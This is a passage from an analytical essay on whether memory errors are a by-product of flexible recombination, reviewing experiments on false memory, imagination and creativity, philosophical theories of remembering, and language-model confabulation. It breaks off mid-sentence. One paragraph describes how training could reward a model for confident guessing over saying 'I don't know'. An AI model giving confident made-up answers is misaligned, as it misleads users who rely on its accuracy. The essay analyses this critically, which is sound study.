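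### Practice at recalling detail

Psychologists can also test the role of episodic memory without studying patients. If imagining draws on episodic retrieval, then practicing retrieval should enrich what people imagine next. Madore, Gaesser and Schacter tested this in 2014 with a method called the episodic specificity induction. The handbook chapter *Memory and Imagination* (2020) cites work using several methods that bear on the hypothesis, including this one.

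Participants first watch a short video. Using techniques developed for questioning witnesses, an interviewer then asks them to picture the setting, the people and the actions, and to report everything they can. In a control condition, participants give only their general impressions of the video. Everyone then looks at new pictures and either uses them as cues to remember a past event or imagine a future one, or describes the pictures themselves.

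After the induction, people gave more details of the events they remembered and of those they imagined. Their descriptions of pictures did not become more detailed. This comparison matters because the interview might simply have taught people to talk at greater length, in which case the descriptions should have grown too. The result is some of the best evidence that healthy people use episodic retrieval when they imagine. It does not show where the retrieved details came from, or whether people combined details of several events. (Researchers have since used the induction to study false recall as well.)

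### Interrupting the network

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is another way to test cause and effect. A coil held against the head induces small currents in the brain and can briefly disrupt the area beneath it. The hippocampus is too deep for the coil to reach directly, so Thakral, Kalinowski and Schacter (2020) targeted a part of the left angular gyrus whose activity rises and falls with that of the hippocampus. They located this spot separately in each participant. In another session, they stimulated the top of the head as a control.

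After stimulation of the angular gyrus, participants produced fewer episodic details when they imagined events. They also had fewer ideas in a test of divergent thinking, which involves giving many different answers to an open question. Their performance did not change significantly on a control task that did not need episodic memory. Scans showed less hippocampal activity during the imagination and divergent thinking tasks, but not during the control task.

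This is stronger evidence of cause than a scan alone, but the cause may not lie in the hippocampus. The coil disrupted the angular gyrus, which may itself contribute to imagining. Thakral, Madore and Schacter's earlier *A Role for the Left Angular Gyrus in Episodic Simulation and Memory* found that stimulating this region reduced episodic detail in both remembering and imagining. In *Specifying a Causal Role for Angular Gyrus in Autobiographical Memory*, similar stimulation made 22 people's memories less detailed when they recalled them freely, but not when they were given specific cues. The details were apparently still in memory, but people were less able to recall them without cues.

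In a meta-analysis, Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues (2026) found that TMS aimed at the hippocampal network improved episodic memory and had less effect on other abilities. Stimulation from the surface of the head can therefore help the network as well as disrupt it, but these findings don't show whether the network recombines details or only retrieves them.

### One process or two

In 2007 Addis and Schacter held that imagination relies on episodic memory. In *Are Episodic Memories Special?* (2018), Addis makes a stronger claim, arguing that remembering and imagining are the same process, constructive simulation, applied to different material. An imagined restaurant dinner, like a remembered one, combines details of particular dinners with general knowledge of restaurants. The difference, she suggests, is that the parts of a remembered event have already occurred together, so they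 come to mind together more easily. She extends the idea to perception, which also combines incoming information with what a person already knows.

The idea has a medieval precedent. Addis notes that the philosopher Ibn Sīnā assigned the power to combine stored images to a separate faculty, whereas Thomas Aquinas thought it simpler for one system to both store and recombine them. Her 2020 model treats remembering and imagining as ends of a continuum. Remembering relies on strong existing links between details, while imagining something new relies more on schemas.

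The shared brain network is a large part of her case, but activity in the same regions does not establish that remembering and imagining are the same process. fMRI divides the brain into small cubes that each contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, and two different processes could use different neurons in the same cube. Teghil and colleagues found hints of such a division on a larger scale. In part of the medial prefrontal cortex, activity shifted gradually from front to back between remembering and imagining. Few people would conclude that remembering, imagining, planning a route and working out what someone else is thinking are all one activity, yet the core network is active during all of them.

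Patients provide a better test, because if a single process handled both tasks, damage to it should impair both. Squire's patients could imagine the future despite poor memory for recent events. People with semantic dementia, who gradually lose general knowledge, can remember past episodes fairly well but struggle to imagine new ones. Addis can answer that imagining needs more general knowledge and remembering needs more perceptual detail, so losing either one affects the two tasks differently. That is plausible, but it makes her view hard to refute, since she could explain almost any mismatch this way.

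The first premise requires recombination to serve imagination and also to cause memory errors, but it does not require a single process. The induction and the scans make it likely that healthy people draw on episodic memory when they imagine events. It is less certain that they do so by joining pieces of separate episodes. None of these experiments measured memory errors. People who imagined a beach had no original event to misremember, and Addis, Wong and Schacter had no record of the past events that people recalled in the scanner. People might use the same parts for remembering and imagining and still seldom confuse the results. To find out, researchers need to know exactly what happened in each original event, have people recombine the events, and then count the details that end up in the wrong memory.

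## By-product errors: whether flexible recombination costs accuracy

Schacter and Addis hold that people pay for flexible recombination with memory errors. This could mean any of three things:

- Recombination sometimes causes an error (an occasional cost).
- People who are better at imagining or inferring make more memory errors (a cost of skill).
- Nothing could recombine experience usefully without also making such errors (an unavoidable cost).

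The first premise of the argument is that the process people use for imagination and inference also produces memory errors. For this to be true, recombining events only has to cause errors sometimes. To show this, researchers have to find that the same people make more errors of the kind recombination would produce when they have just recombined two events than when they have not. To show that people who are better at recombining events also make more of these errors, researchers would have to test many people on both and find that the scores rise together, even among people whose memories are equally good in other respects.

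The first kind of loss of accuracy does not imply the second. For example, someone who types faster than usual makes more mistakes, but fast typists generally make fewer mistakes than slow ones.

The claim that the errors are unavoidable is the hardest to establish. Experiments can show that people make errors when they recombine events, but not that they had to make them. The claim also requires an explanation of why every way of getting the benefit would produce the errors, and a single system with the benefit and no errors would refute it. The second premise is this claim applied to human memory: nobody could remove people's memory errors without losing some of the benefit.

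### The man, the boy and the toy truck

People sometimes merge two events from their own lives, for example by remembering a friend's dog at one picnic when they met it at another. Psychologists call this a conjunction error, since the parts are real and only the combination is false. *Flexible Retrieval* (Carpenter and Schacter, 2017) cites research on such errors by Aleea Devitt and colleagues, among others. These errors show that people can combine memories wrongly, but not that the combining was useful at the time. Carpenter and Schacter knew of no experiment that had tested whether the recombination behind a correct inference also produces errors, so they designed one.

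Participants studied pictures of everyday scenes for ten seconds each. In one, a man (A) appears with a toy truck (B) in a room with a white couch. In another, a boy (C) appears with the same truck in a room with a brown couch. No picture shows the man and the boy together. The experimenters told participants to learn which person went with which object and which people shared an object. There were 24 of these sets, plus some unconnected pictures that made the task harder.

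A day or two later, the participants took an inference test. They saw the man and had to choose which of two people was connected with him. Both people came from scenes the participants had studied, so picking the more familiar face did not help.

Participants also answered questions about background details, such as the colour of the couch in the man's scene. The options were the right colour (white), the colour from the boy's scene (brown) and a colour from neither scene (grey). Participants then said where they remembered seeing that detail. Carpenter and Schacter counted a false memory when a participant chose brown and placed it in the man's scene or in both scenes. Participants answered these questions before the inference test for half of the sets and after it for the other half.

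Each of the four experiments had 24 participants in the main analysis. The table gives the percentage of detail questions that led to a false memory, broken down by when participants answered them and whether they got the inference right.

| Experiment | Details first, inference right | Details first, inference wrong | Details afterwards, inference right | Details afterwards, inference wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
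| 1 | 21% | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| 2 | 22% | 25% | 28% | 22% |
| 3 | 22% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 23% | 26% | 23% |

In every experiment, participants had more false memories after a correct inference than after a wrong one. When the detail questions came first, there was no such difference.

The timing matters because people can connect the man and the boy in two ways. While studying the boy's scene, they may think of the man who had the same truck and store all three together. Or they may store the two scenes separately and join them only when the test question requires it. The extra errors appeared only after participants had made the connection. If joining the scenes during study had mixed up the couches, errors would already have been more common before the inference test in the sets that participants went on to get right. Carpenter and Schacter concluded that recombination at retrieval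 had led participants to remember the brown couch in the man's room.

Poorer memory for the scenes by the end does not explain the errors, because participants should then have chosen more grey couches too, and they did not. Having both scenes in mind, whether or not participants connected them, does not explain the errors either. The analysis included only sets for which participants remembered both direct pairings, the man with the truck and the boy with the truck, so they should have been able to bring both scenes to mind even when they failed to make the inference.

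In the first experiment, participants who did not know the answer to an inference question had to guess, so the second added a "neither" option. The third put half an hour of unrelated tasks between the inference test and the later detail questions, and the errors persisted. In all three, participants had also answered questions about the direct pairings before the later detail questions, which might have caused the errors. The fourth moved those questions to the end, and the pattern was the same. A follow-up, *Reinstatement of item specific contextual details during retrieval*, links these false memories to contextual details that people bring back to mind at retrieval.

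### How large the effect is

False memories were five to seven percentage points more common after a correct inference than when the detail questions came first. Carpenter and Schacter say the effect is not large. The comparison with wrong inferences also rests on few cases. In the first experiment, participants got about 80% of the inferences right, so a typical participant got only two or three wrong among the 12 sets in each half. The researchers had to leave out a few people who made no wrong inferences.

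Participants also found the detail questions very hard, choosing the right detail and placing it in the right scene only 16% to 24% of the time. Almost as often, they chose a detail from neither scene and claimed to have seen it. Many of the brown couch answers in the table were therefore probably guesses, so the evidence for recombination is the increase in those answers, not their overall rate.

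In the first experiment, correct memories also became more common after a correct inference, rising from 17% to 23%, and participants gave fewer "unsure" answers about where a correct detail came from. Making the connection may have left them more willing to commit to an answer, right or wrong. But if that were the whole explanation, they should also have reported more grey couches. Correct memories did not increase significantly in the other three experiments.

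Correct memories did not fall significantly in any of the four experiments. People who connected the man with the boy put more brown couches in the wrong room, but they remembered about as many white couches as before. The experiments therefore found more errors of one kind, but no clear evidence that correct memories were lost.

This does not rule out errors that arise during study. Participants saw each scene only once, whereas earlier research suggests people tend to store linked events together when they encounter them repeatedly. Carpenter and Schacter accept that with repetition, joining events during study might also cause mix-ups. *Interactions between Memory and New Learning*, a review of brain-imaging research, likewise concludes that integrating memories may come "at the expense of episode-specific distinctions".

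### Imagining a holiday

Carpenter and Schacter studied inference, while Dewhurst, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive false memory*, looked for similar errors from imagining the future. They used the DRM task and counted how often people falsely remembered the critical lures, which are words related to those on the lists but missing from them.

In the first experiment, 120 students studied six word lists. Some remembered a past holiday, others imagined a future one, and both groups rated how relevant each word was to that holiday. Half of each group had to concentrate on planning the holiday. The remaining students rated only how pleasant the words were. Everyone then took an unexpected recall test.

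Students who had imagined a future holiday falsely recalled an average of 2.17 of the six critical lures, or 2.33 if they had concentrated on planning it. Those who had remembered a past holiday falsely recalled 1.33, with or without planning, and those who had rated pleasantness recalled 0.58. The groups did not differ significantly in how many words they recalled that were actually on the lists. Telling students to plan made little difference, though anyone who imagines a future holiday may do some planning without being told to.

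Two more experiments used recognition tests and focused on the planning versions. In one, students falsely recognised 66% of the lures after thinking about a future holiday and 56% after thinking about a past one, but this difference disappeared for students who saw the words from different lists in a random order. In the other experiment, the rates were 47% and 37%.

Dewhurst and colleagues decided which students would imagine the future, so their results are good evidence that imagining it caused the extra errors. The results are weaker evidence that the errors were a by-product of something beneficial, because the researchers did not measure how well anyone imagined a holiday, and imagining one did not improve memory for the words actually presented.

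The errors may also have had little to do with mixing up past events. Dewhurst and colleagues suggest that people think more flexibly about the future than about the past, which could bring more associated words to mind. They also mention that people who think about the future may form a stronger memory of the gist. Their experiments could not distinguish these explanations, and neither requires people to combine details from two episodes.

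Imagining can also reduce errors. Many people who read "the karate champion hit the cinder block" later remember that the block broke, though this was not in the sentence. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* used sentences of this kind and found that imagining the actions made such errors less common. People who picture an action may store more detail about it, which could help them remember the sentence accurately.

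### Practising recall and recalling too much

The episodic specificity induction, the interview in which people practise recalling a video in detail, allows a closer comparison of benefits and errors. It helps people imagine events in more detail afterwards and think of more uses for everyday objects. But nobody can check whether the details of an imagined event are accurate, so the earlier experiments did not show whether the induction helps people retrieve true details or construct plausible ones.

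Thakral, Madore and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive constructive processes*, used the DRM task to test whether practice at recalling details affects false memory. They had reasons to expect either a decrease or an increase. People who have just practised might demand a detailed memory of a word before accepting it, and so reject the lure. Alternatively, the practice might help them construct details of all kinds, including details of hearing "sweet" when nobody had said it.

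In the first of their five experiments, participants had the induction before they heard the lists. In the other four, they had it afterwards, just before the recall test, and falsely recalled more critical lures than after the control interview. The induction had no effect on their recall of the real words, which the researchers would have expected to improve if the induction had mainly helped people retrieve accurate details.

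One short interview can therefore enrich what people imagine and increase their false memories. This is some of the best evidence that the benefit and the errors have a common cause, though the two effects come from separate experiments with different participants.

The loss of accuracy may depend on what people are trying to remember. The researchers adapted the induction from the cognitive interview, which police officers use with witnesses. According to the meta-analyses that Thakral and colleagues cite, the cognitive interview mainly helps witnesses recall accurate details of a recent event. It also produces a smaller increase in inaccurate details, such as a black coat that was really red. A witness to a robbery has many more true details to recall than someone trying to remember a list of words.

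The timing of the interview can also matter. In one study, people watched a film of a crime, went through a cognitive interview, and then read a misleading account of the crime. They were more likely to include the account's errors in their final recollections than people who had done an unrelated task instead of the interview. In another study, which used a different method, the interview protected people against misleading information.

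### Creative people and false memories

The experiments so far changed what people did before a memory test. If skill makes memory less accurate, more skilled people should make more errors. In research cited by Dewhurst and colleagues, experts were more likely to "recall" words from their own field that were not on a list. One word in a subject may bring another to mind more easily when a person's knowledge of it is better organised.

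Thakral, Devitt and colleagues (2021), in *Linking creativity and false memory*, looked for a similar link with creativity. In two online experiments with 52 people each, participants studied eight DRM lists, took a memory test, and then had eight minutes to type as many uses for a brick as they could. The researchers scored the quantity of ideas, which covered their number, variety and detail, and scored originality separately.

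People who produced more ideas also had more false memories. The correlation between the number of ideas and false recognition was 0.49 in the first experiment and 0.51 in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with false recall, measured in the second experiment, was 0.37. Originality had weaker correlations with false memories, between 0.17 and 0.30, and none was strong enough to be reliable given how many correlations the researchers had calculated.

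Thakral and colleagues suggest that listing uses for a brick and recalling studied words both require people to generate their own cues and use them to fill in missing details. A tendency to put down whatever comes to mind could also lead some people to list more uses and type more words they had never studied. But those people should then type more of the studied words too, and the number of ideas had almost no correlation with the number of studied words recalled (0.01).

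The result is less clear than the correlations suggest. Participants also solved word puzzles by finding one word that goes with three others, such as "bath" for "room", "blood" and "salts". When the researchers used puzzle scores, originality and quantity together to predict false recognition, only puzzle scores were a significant predictor in the first experiment, and only quantity was in the second. The puzzles resemble the DRM task because several words bring a related one to mind in both, so the link between puzzle scores and false recognition provides little evidence about creativity in general.

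The same laboratory found the link between ideas and false memories again in two later experiments. It also found that people who thought of more steps towards solving a fictional problem, such as finding a lost watch, falsely recalled more lures. For more ordinary problems, such as organising a move, this link appeared only when people had worked on the fictional problems first. The laboratory had to exclude many online participants from these studies, including more than half in two experiments, mostly because they admitted to cheating or had not followed the instructions.

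Even if the link is real, it concerns how many ideas people have, not how good the ideas are. Someone who thinks of 20 uses for a brick may have no more good ideas than someone who thinks of five.

### People who generalise well

The largest of these studies, *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm* (Warner, Frank and colleagues, 2026), gives little support to the researchers' prediction that people who generalise well would have more false memories. They tested 202 people on the DRM task, four measures of generalisation, and four measures of memory for detail.

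One of the generalisation tasks was much like Carpenter and Schacter's. Participants learned that coffee went with a blanket and the blanket went with cherries, and then had to connect the coffee with the cherries. In another, they learned that two people liked the same place and that one of them also liked a second place. The task tested whether they would assume that the other person liked the second place too. In the remaining two, they sorted new faces into families and new cartoon animals into types.

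Warner and colleagues measured memory for detail by asking participants, for example, to distinguish a hammer they had seen from a similar one, or to pick out an object's exact colour. They then combined each set of four measures into a single score.

On average, participants falsely recalled 2.13 of the five critical lures. Contrary to the prediction, those who generalised better had slightly fewer false recalls. The correlation was −0.15, so generalisation accounted for only about 2% of the variance in false recall. False recall also correlated negatively with memory for detail (−0.22) and with scores on the coffee-and-cherries task alone (−0.16).

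People with a good memory for detail also tended to generalise well, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two scores. This is unsurprising, since connecting the coffee with the cherries requires remembering both pairs. Good generalisers might therefore have had fewer false memories simply because they remembered more, so Warner and colleagues estimated the effect of each ability while holding the other constant. Better memory for detail still predicted fewer false recalls, but better generalisation no longer predicted either more or fewer.

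Yet generalisation did predict how many real words people recalled, even with memory for detail held constant. Warner and colleagues suggest that good generalisers notice the theme of a list and use it to remember the words. If so, they benefited from the theme without falsely remembering the lure more often than other people. That is surprising if, as many psychologists think, retaining the gist of a list makes people remember words that were not on it.

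The measure of false recall was rather unreliable, because it used only five lists and a person could easily have scored differently on another day. Its reliability was 0.47, so even a perfect relationship with another ability would appear as a correlation of no more than about 0.69. The study could therefore have missed a modest tendency for people who generalise better to have more false recall. But all four generalisation measures correlated negatively with false recall, and unreliability does not normally turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

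Other evidence is mixed. As Warner and colleagues report, Varga and colleagues (2019) compared people's false memories with their ability to infer new facts from ones they had learned. The researchers found no relationship in their first experiment, but some sign of one in another experiment that presented new inferences as something positive rather than as false memories.

Studies of brain damage fit the idea of a shared process better. Warren and colleagues (2014) found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, had fewer false recalls than healthy people. Other studies have found that such patients are also poor at connecting related events. False recall and the ability to connect events may well depend on the same region, but an injury that reduces both does not show that they are inseparable in healthy people.

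Some findings suggest that false memories are not a by-product of skill. Even Schacter's 2012 review, which argues that many memory distortions come from useful processes, cites a link between distortion and lower intelligence. *Intuitive thinking predicts false memory formation* reports that people who rely on intuition have more false memories. In its second study, encouraging people to think intuitively also increased false recall, though not false recognition. The paper attributes these errors mainly to a failure to suppress words that come strongly to mind. If that is right, some people have more false memories because they are worse at holding back wrong words, rather than better at thinking of new ones.

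### Comparing answers and comparing people

Carpenter and Schacter's results address a different question from Warner's, although the two seem to conflict. Carpenter and Schacter compared answers from the same people, so differences in memory or intelligence between participants cannot explain the result. But this comparison does not show whether people who are good at inference have worse memories. Someone who makes many inferences has more opportunities to remember a couch in the wrong room, though they may also have stored the rooms in more detail.

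Warner and colleagues measured these differences between people, but their design gave inference little chance to cause an error. Participants did the coffee-and-cherries task separately from the DRM task, and connecting coffee with cherries could hardly change anyone's memory of a list of words about sleep. Warner and colleagues similarly suggest that Carpenter and Schacter's errors may arise only when people connect separate experiences because a task requires it. A person's general tendency to fall for lures may have other causes.

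A defender of the adaptive view might therefore reasonably dismiss Warner's result because the DRM task does not measure recombination errors. But this objection would also weaken much of the evidence for that view, since Dewhurst's holiday experiments and both of Thakral's studies used the same task. As Thakral and colleagues acknowledge, people who make many DRM errors do not seem especially likely to accept misinformation, so these tests may not all measure one general tendency to misremember. A better test of whether skill at recombination leads to more errors would be to give Carpenter and Schacter's scenes to a few hundred people and see whether those who made the most correct inferences also misplaced the most couches, after controlling for memory for detail.

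Thakral's and Warner's results may also be compatible. People do well at listing uses for a brick by producing possibilities, and hardly any answer is wrong. Connecting coffee with cherries has one right answer, so people have to find the right combination and reject the others. False memories could correlate with the ability to produce possibilities but not with the ability to find the right one. The link with creativity would then reflect how readily people generate combinations more than how well they use them.

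### The cost that the evidence supports

The evidence supports the claim that flexible recombination sometimes reduces accuracy. Carpenter and Schacter found this effect in four experiments, in the same people and for the specific details that recombination would be expected to mix up. The effect and the samples were small, but the induction experiments make a common cause more plausible. Together, these results make the first premise likely, at least for inference. The evidence is less direct for imagination, because nobody in these experiments imagined a future event and then mixed up the past events it came from.

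A cost of skill is doubtful. People who produce many ideas seem to have more false memories, but people who generalise well do not.

The experiments do not show that flexible recombination must reduce accuracy. After a correct inference, about three quarters of the detail questions did not lead to a false memory, so people can often connect two scenes without mixing up their details. This does not prove that anyone could do so every time, but it may be possible. Warner and colleagues point to proposals that people store an experience at several levels of detail at once, which would let them connect events without losing the separate records. Carpenter and Schacter's participants remembered about as many correct details after an inference as before, as one would expect if the original records had survived.

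Keeping separate records would take more storage and effort, but people could do it without giving up any imagination or inference, contrary to the second premise.

Results from DRM lists hint that accuracy can improve without a loss elsewhere. When people study a list several times, they remember more of the real words and fewer of the lures. Researchers could try the same with the man, the boy and the truck by showing each scene more often. If the misplaced couches became rarer and people still made as many correct inferences, that would be evidence against the second premise, at least for this kind of error.

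## Function: whether a false memory is a malfunction

People who think memory errors are harmless or useful often call them "a feature, not a bug". This is a claim about function, or what a system is for, and it could mean either that memory is working properly when it produces an error or that the error itself does some good. Evidence that memory is working properly does not show that the error does any good. A smoke alarm that goes off because of burnt toast is working properly, since its job is to detect smoke, but the false alarm is no use to anyone.

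### Two senses of "adaptive"

Schacter defines adaptive constructive processes as ones that play a useful role in memory and thinking but produce errors as a result. He uses "adaptive" to mean only that these processes benefit the person, and he makes no claim about how they evolved. Biologists often use the word in a stronger sense, to mean that a trait exists because it helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce.

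A trait can be adaptive in the sense of being useful even if natural selection did not directly produce it. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, give the example of reading. People have brain mechanisms specialised for it, but writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced them directly. Boyle and Brown also review the functions that researchers have proposed for episodic memory, such as finding hidden food, learning and simulating the future, and find that nobody has conclusively established any of them. Episodic memory may be a by-product of the ability to imagine the future, with no function of its own.

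Schacter's more modest claim is easier to test, because researchers can measure benefits in living people. But they also have to measure the harms, and some of these affect foresight, the ability that is supposed to justify the errors. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take, and Schacter cites evidence that this is partly because they misremember how long it took before. Imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely without any new evidence. Before the 1976 US presidential election, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would, and the same was true of Gerald Ford.

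Schacter thinks the benefits of simulation outweigh these drawbacks. Even if he is right, a particular error may still do only harm. Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, accepts that common misremembering can be adaptive, but notes that even trivial mistakes can have bad effects when a witness makes them in court.

### De Brigard's argument

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard makes a bolder claim, about what memory is for. His doctoral dissertation, *Reconstructing Memory* (2011), gave an early version of an argument he published in 2014 as "Is Memory for Remembering?". The argument is roughly as follows.

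1. Healthy people often misremember.
2. Their errors are systematic, in that people mostly misremember things that could plausibly have happened.
3. If memory's function were to reproduce the past faithfully, it would be a system that malfunctions often and systematically.
4. It is more likely that memory has a wider function, which it can perform even when it gets the past wrong.

De Brigard concludes that memory is part of a larger system that recombines pieces of experience into events that might have happened, which helps people anticipate what may happen next. Remembering what did happen is only one of the things the system does.

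He cites laboratory errors, such as those in the DRM task, and distortions from ordinary life. People remember some events from an onlooker's point of view, seeing themselves in the scene. They also remember recent events as more distant than they were, and distant events as more recent.

De Brigard's main example adapts the experiment with the red Datsun. A driver sees the car go past a yield sign but pays no attention to the sign, and a policeman later asks about the "stop sign". The driver has seen far more stop signs than yield signs in such places, and so wrongly remembers a stop sign. De Brigard still thinks the memory mechanism "was working just fine". He allows that memory may be malfunctioning when someone remembers something wildly implausible, such as having dated a celebrity.

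One objection is that a system can have a function that it often fails to perform. Meerkats now have fewer predators, so more of their alarm calls are false, but the function of the calls is still to warn of predators. De Brigard replies that the meerkats' surroundings have changed, whereas no comparable change has made human memory less reliable. He adds that a correct alarm is clearly better than a false one, but an exact memory may be no more useful than a sketchy one.

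Neither reply deals with the stop sign. A system whose only function was to remember the past accurately would also fill a gap with the most likely candidate, because that gives it the best chance of being right. Its errors would be systematic and plausible, as De Brigard describes, and they would come from missing information rather than a malfunction. His third premise therefore fails, since memory could have the function of reproducing the past and still make these errors while working properly. The first premise is also less secure than the laboratory results suggest, because people who described real events in their own words made few errors in the study by Diamond, Armson and Levine.

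The better evidence that memory has a wider function is that remembering and imagining use much the same brain network. When De Brigard and his colleagues scanned people imagining different outcomes for events in their own lives, many of the same regions were active. This makes it plausible that memory contributes to more than remembering, but it is little evidence of why memory evolved. De Brigard mostly defines a function by what a system contributes to the organism, and Boyle and Brown warn against inferring a trait's evolutionary function directly from its present role.

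Even if he is right about the wider function, producing errors is not part of it. De Brigard (2025), in *A trip down philosophy of memory lane*, calls them a "natural byproduct" of reconstruction. Similarly, the thumping of a healthy heart is useful to doctors, but the heart's function is to pump blood. Evolution can keep a memory system that makes errors if preventing them would be a greater disadvantage than making them.

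### Remembering without a trace

If memory is for constructing possible events, remembering may be a way of imagining. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) defends a version of this view called the simulation theory. On this theory, a person remembers an event when they imagine it as part of their own past and what they imagine is produced by a reliable system, meaning one that tends to give accurate results. The system may draw on information from the original experience, but it does not have to.

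The rival causal theory, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed in 1966, holds that a person remembers an event only if their experience of it left a trace that helps to produce what they now bring to mind. More recent versions allow a person to add details from elsewhere, as long as the trace still contributes.

Suppose Anna's parents took her to a lighthouse when she was seven, and she has forgotten the visit so completely that no trace of it remains. One day she pictures the wind blowing her father's hat into the sea at a lighthouse, and she takes this for a memory. By chance, the scene matches what happened on the visit.

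On the causal theory, Anna isn't remembering, because the visit itself contributed nothing to what she pictured. On the simulation theory, the answer depends on how she came to picture it. If she tends to produce vivid childhood scenes whether or not they happened, this is veridical confabulation, Michaelian's term for an invention that happens to be true. (Most definitions require a confabulation to be false, but he points out that the same process can produce a true statement or a false one.) But if she usually gets her childhood right, even when she has only general knowledge of her family to go on, the theory seems to count this as remembering, which is hard to accept because she was merely lucky about the hat.

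Michaelian has since conceded that the theory has a problem with luck. In *A Virtue Theory of Memory (Error)*, Michaelian (2021) compares this problem to a well-known one about knowledge. Someone with good eyesight looks at a sheep-shaped rock and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the rock. The belief is true and eyesight is generally reliable, but most philosophers would deny that the person knows there is a sheep. One solution is that people know something only if they are right because of ability rather than luck. Michaelian proposes a similar condition for memory, which would presumably rule out Anna's lighthouse.

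McCarroll (2020), in *Remembering the Personal Past*, argues that the simulation theory also makes forgetting hard to explain. If photographs and relatives' stories can supply all the material for a memory, people should in principle be able to remember almost anything they have learned about their own past. Salvador Dalí claimed to remember being in the womb, and McCarroll thinks the theory can't easily explain why he didn't. Yet most adults remember nothing from before about age two to four. The causal theory's simple explanation is that those years left no usable trace.

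Both theories count a false memory as an error, and this agreement matters more for the slogan than their differences. The simulation theory relies more heavily on accuracy, because it has no memory trace to distinguish remembering from imagining. Treating memory as a form of imagination therefore doesn't stop false memories from being errors, although the theories disagree about which errors count as misremembering and which as confabulation.

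### Memory as evidence for other people

The cognitive scientists Mahr and Csibra argue that episodic memory serves communication. People have to justify claims about what they owe and are owed, and they can often do so only by referring to a specific past event. To justify saying that his neighbour owes him £50, Tom has to remember lending the money, not just know how loans usually work. If memory is for settling such claims, a false memory of a loan is a failure, however plausible it is.

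Boyle and Brown think memory may have several functions, so it could serve both communication and simulation. In that case, the same error could be harmless when Tom plans a holiday and serious when he gives evidence.

But communication does not always favour accuracy. If nobody can check Tom's story, a memory that errs in his favour may serve him better than a true one. John Dean's wishful errors about the September meeting fit this pattern, since he did not know about the tapes. Mahr and Csibra's proposal therefore gives good reason to expect accurate memories where listeners can check what they hear, but weaker reason elsewhere.

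### What counts as failure in a language model

The origins of language models are less mysterious, because companies know what they trained the models to do. Next-word training rewards good prediction, whether or not the text is true. If most texts about an obscure battle repeat the same wrong date, a model that gives that date has predicted well. If the model has too little information, its best prediction spreads probability over several plausible dates. The software then picks one, which fills the gap much as the stop sign did in the driver's memory. That date may be false even though the model predicted as well as its information allowed.

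But companies sell the finished model as an assistant, and someone who asks an assistant for a date wants the right one. Undark's argument that ChatGPT was working as designed when it gave Mars a population of 2.5 billion is easiest to defend if we judge the model on next-word prediction. The answer is a failure if we judge it as an assistant's. If a novelist wants help with a story about colonies on Mars, though, 2.5 billion may be a good number, and the model fails if it gives a different one in the next chapter.

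An invented number in a novel is not a confabulation, so its usefulness does not show that confabulation is valuable. It also does not show whether a model could invent freely in a story and still answer questions about Mars accurately.

Training could also select for confabulation without making it beneficial. If people rating a model's answers prefer a confident falsehood to "I don't know" because they cannot tell that it is false, or if a test gives credit for lucky guesses, training would favour confident guessing. Guessing would then be one of the model's functions in the historical sense, even though it left users worse off.

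As with Anna's lighthouse, a model with no usable information about when a minor poet died may still name the right year. A test would mark the answer correct, even though the model produced it the same way it would have produced a wrong one. Counting false answers therefore understates how often a model makes things up.

### Whether false answers tell better stories

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, argue that false answers have some value in themselves, or at least accompany something valuable. They studied replies from three dialogue datasets used to measure hallucination. To score how much each reply resembled a story, they trained a language model on Reddit posts that experts had labeled as stories or non-stories. The score is the probability the model assigns to a text being a story.

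| Collection | Source of the hallucinated replies | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies were more like stories in all three collections, but these averages are weak evidence about chatbots. People wrote the FaithDial replies, and the difference was smallest in HaluEval, the only collection in which all the hallucinations came from ChatGPT. In HaluEval, the 75th percentile score was slightly higher for true replies (0.768) than for hallucinated ones (0.759). In FaithDial, the "true" group also included replies that the annotators had labelled generic or uncooperative. Such replies are unlikely to resemble stories, so some of the difference may come from including them rather than from whether the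 replies were true.

Sui and colleagues also conclude that hallucinated replies are more coherent, but the analysis they report tests whether story-like replies are more coherent and does not directly compare hallucinated replies with true ones. The link it found was statistically significant but tiny. With more than 65,000 replies, even a very weak relationship can reach significance, and a standard measure of how well the story score predicted coherence was only 0.004, where 0 means no predictive value.

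Sui and colleagues base their case for the value of hallucinations on research about people. Stories help people make sense of events, persuade each other and recover from trauma, so the researchers suggest that story-like confabulations may help in similar ways. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether users benefit and cannot say whether being more like a story makes a reply more coherent.

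A true reply can also tell a story, so these benefits do not depend on falsehood. If stories are more persuasive, a false one may do more harm than a dull error, because the reader is more likely to believe it. In FaithDial, replies became less story-like when workers edited them to fit the facts supplied, which suggests that correction may have a downside. But the workers were correcting answers to requests for information, so their edits do not show that a more accurate model would write worse stories for people who want them.

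Sui and colleagues propose to study whether people benefit more from story-like confabulations than from factual replies that are less like stories. If people do benefit more, the storytelling could explain the whole result. A fairer test would compare false replies with true ones that tell a story equally well.

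## Compression: models that store experience by reconstructing it

A driver who remembers a stop sign where there was a yield sign has filled a gap in memory with the most likely sign. Several research groups have built computer models of memory that fill gaps in the same way, using the kinds of neural network that also generate images and text. These models offer the most exact comparison available between human memory and generative AI, because a researcher can change only how much a model stores and measure how its errors and inventions change.

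These models all store a short code for each experience, because they have too little capacity to keep every experience in full. They also learn regularities across experiences, such as what kitchens usually contain. Given a cue, a model retrieves the code and uses the regularities to rebuild the rest. This is called lossy compression, because the rebuilt version differs somewhat from the original. An MP3 file works on a similar principle, leaving out sound that listeners are unlikely to miss.

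### Why the best guess is a distorted one

Suppose the fish in a lake have an average length of 60 centimetres, with a variance of 100, so that a typical fish is about 10 centimetres longer or shorter than average. An angler's memory trace of any one fish equals its true length plus random noise, which also has a variance of 100. If both follow a bell curve, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is

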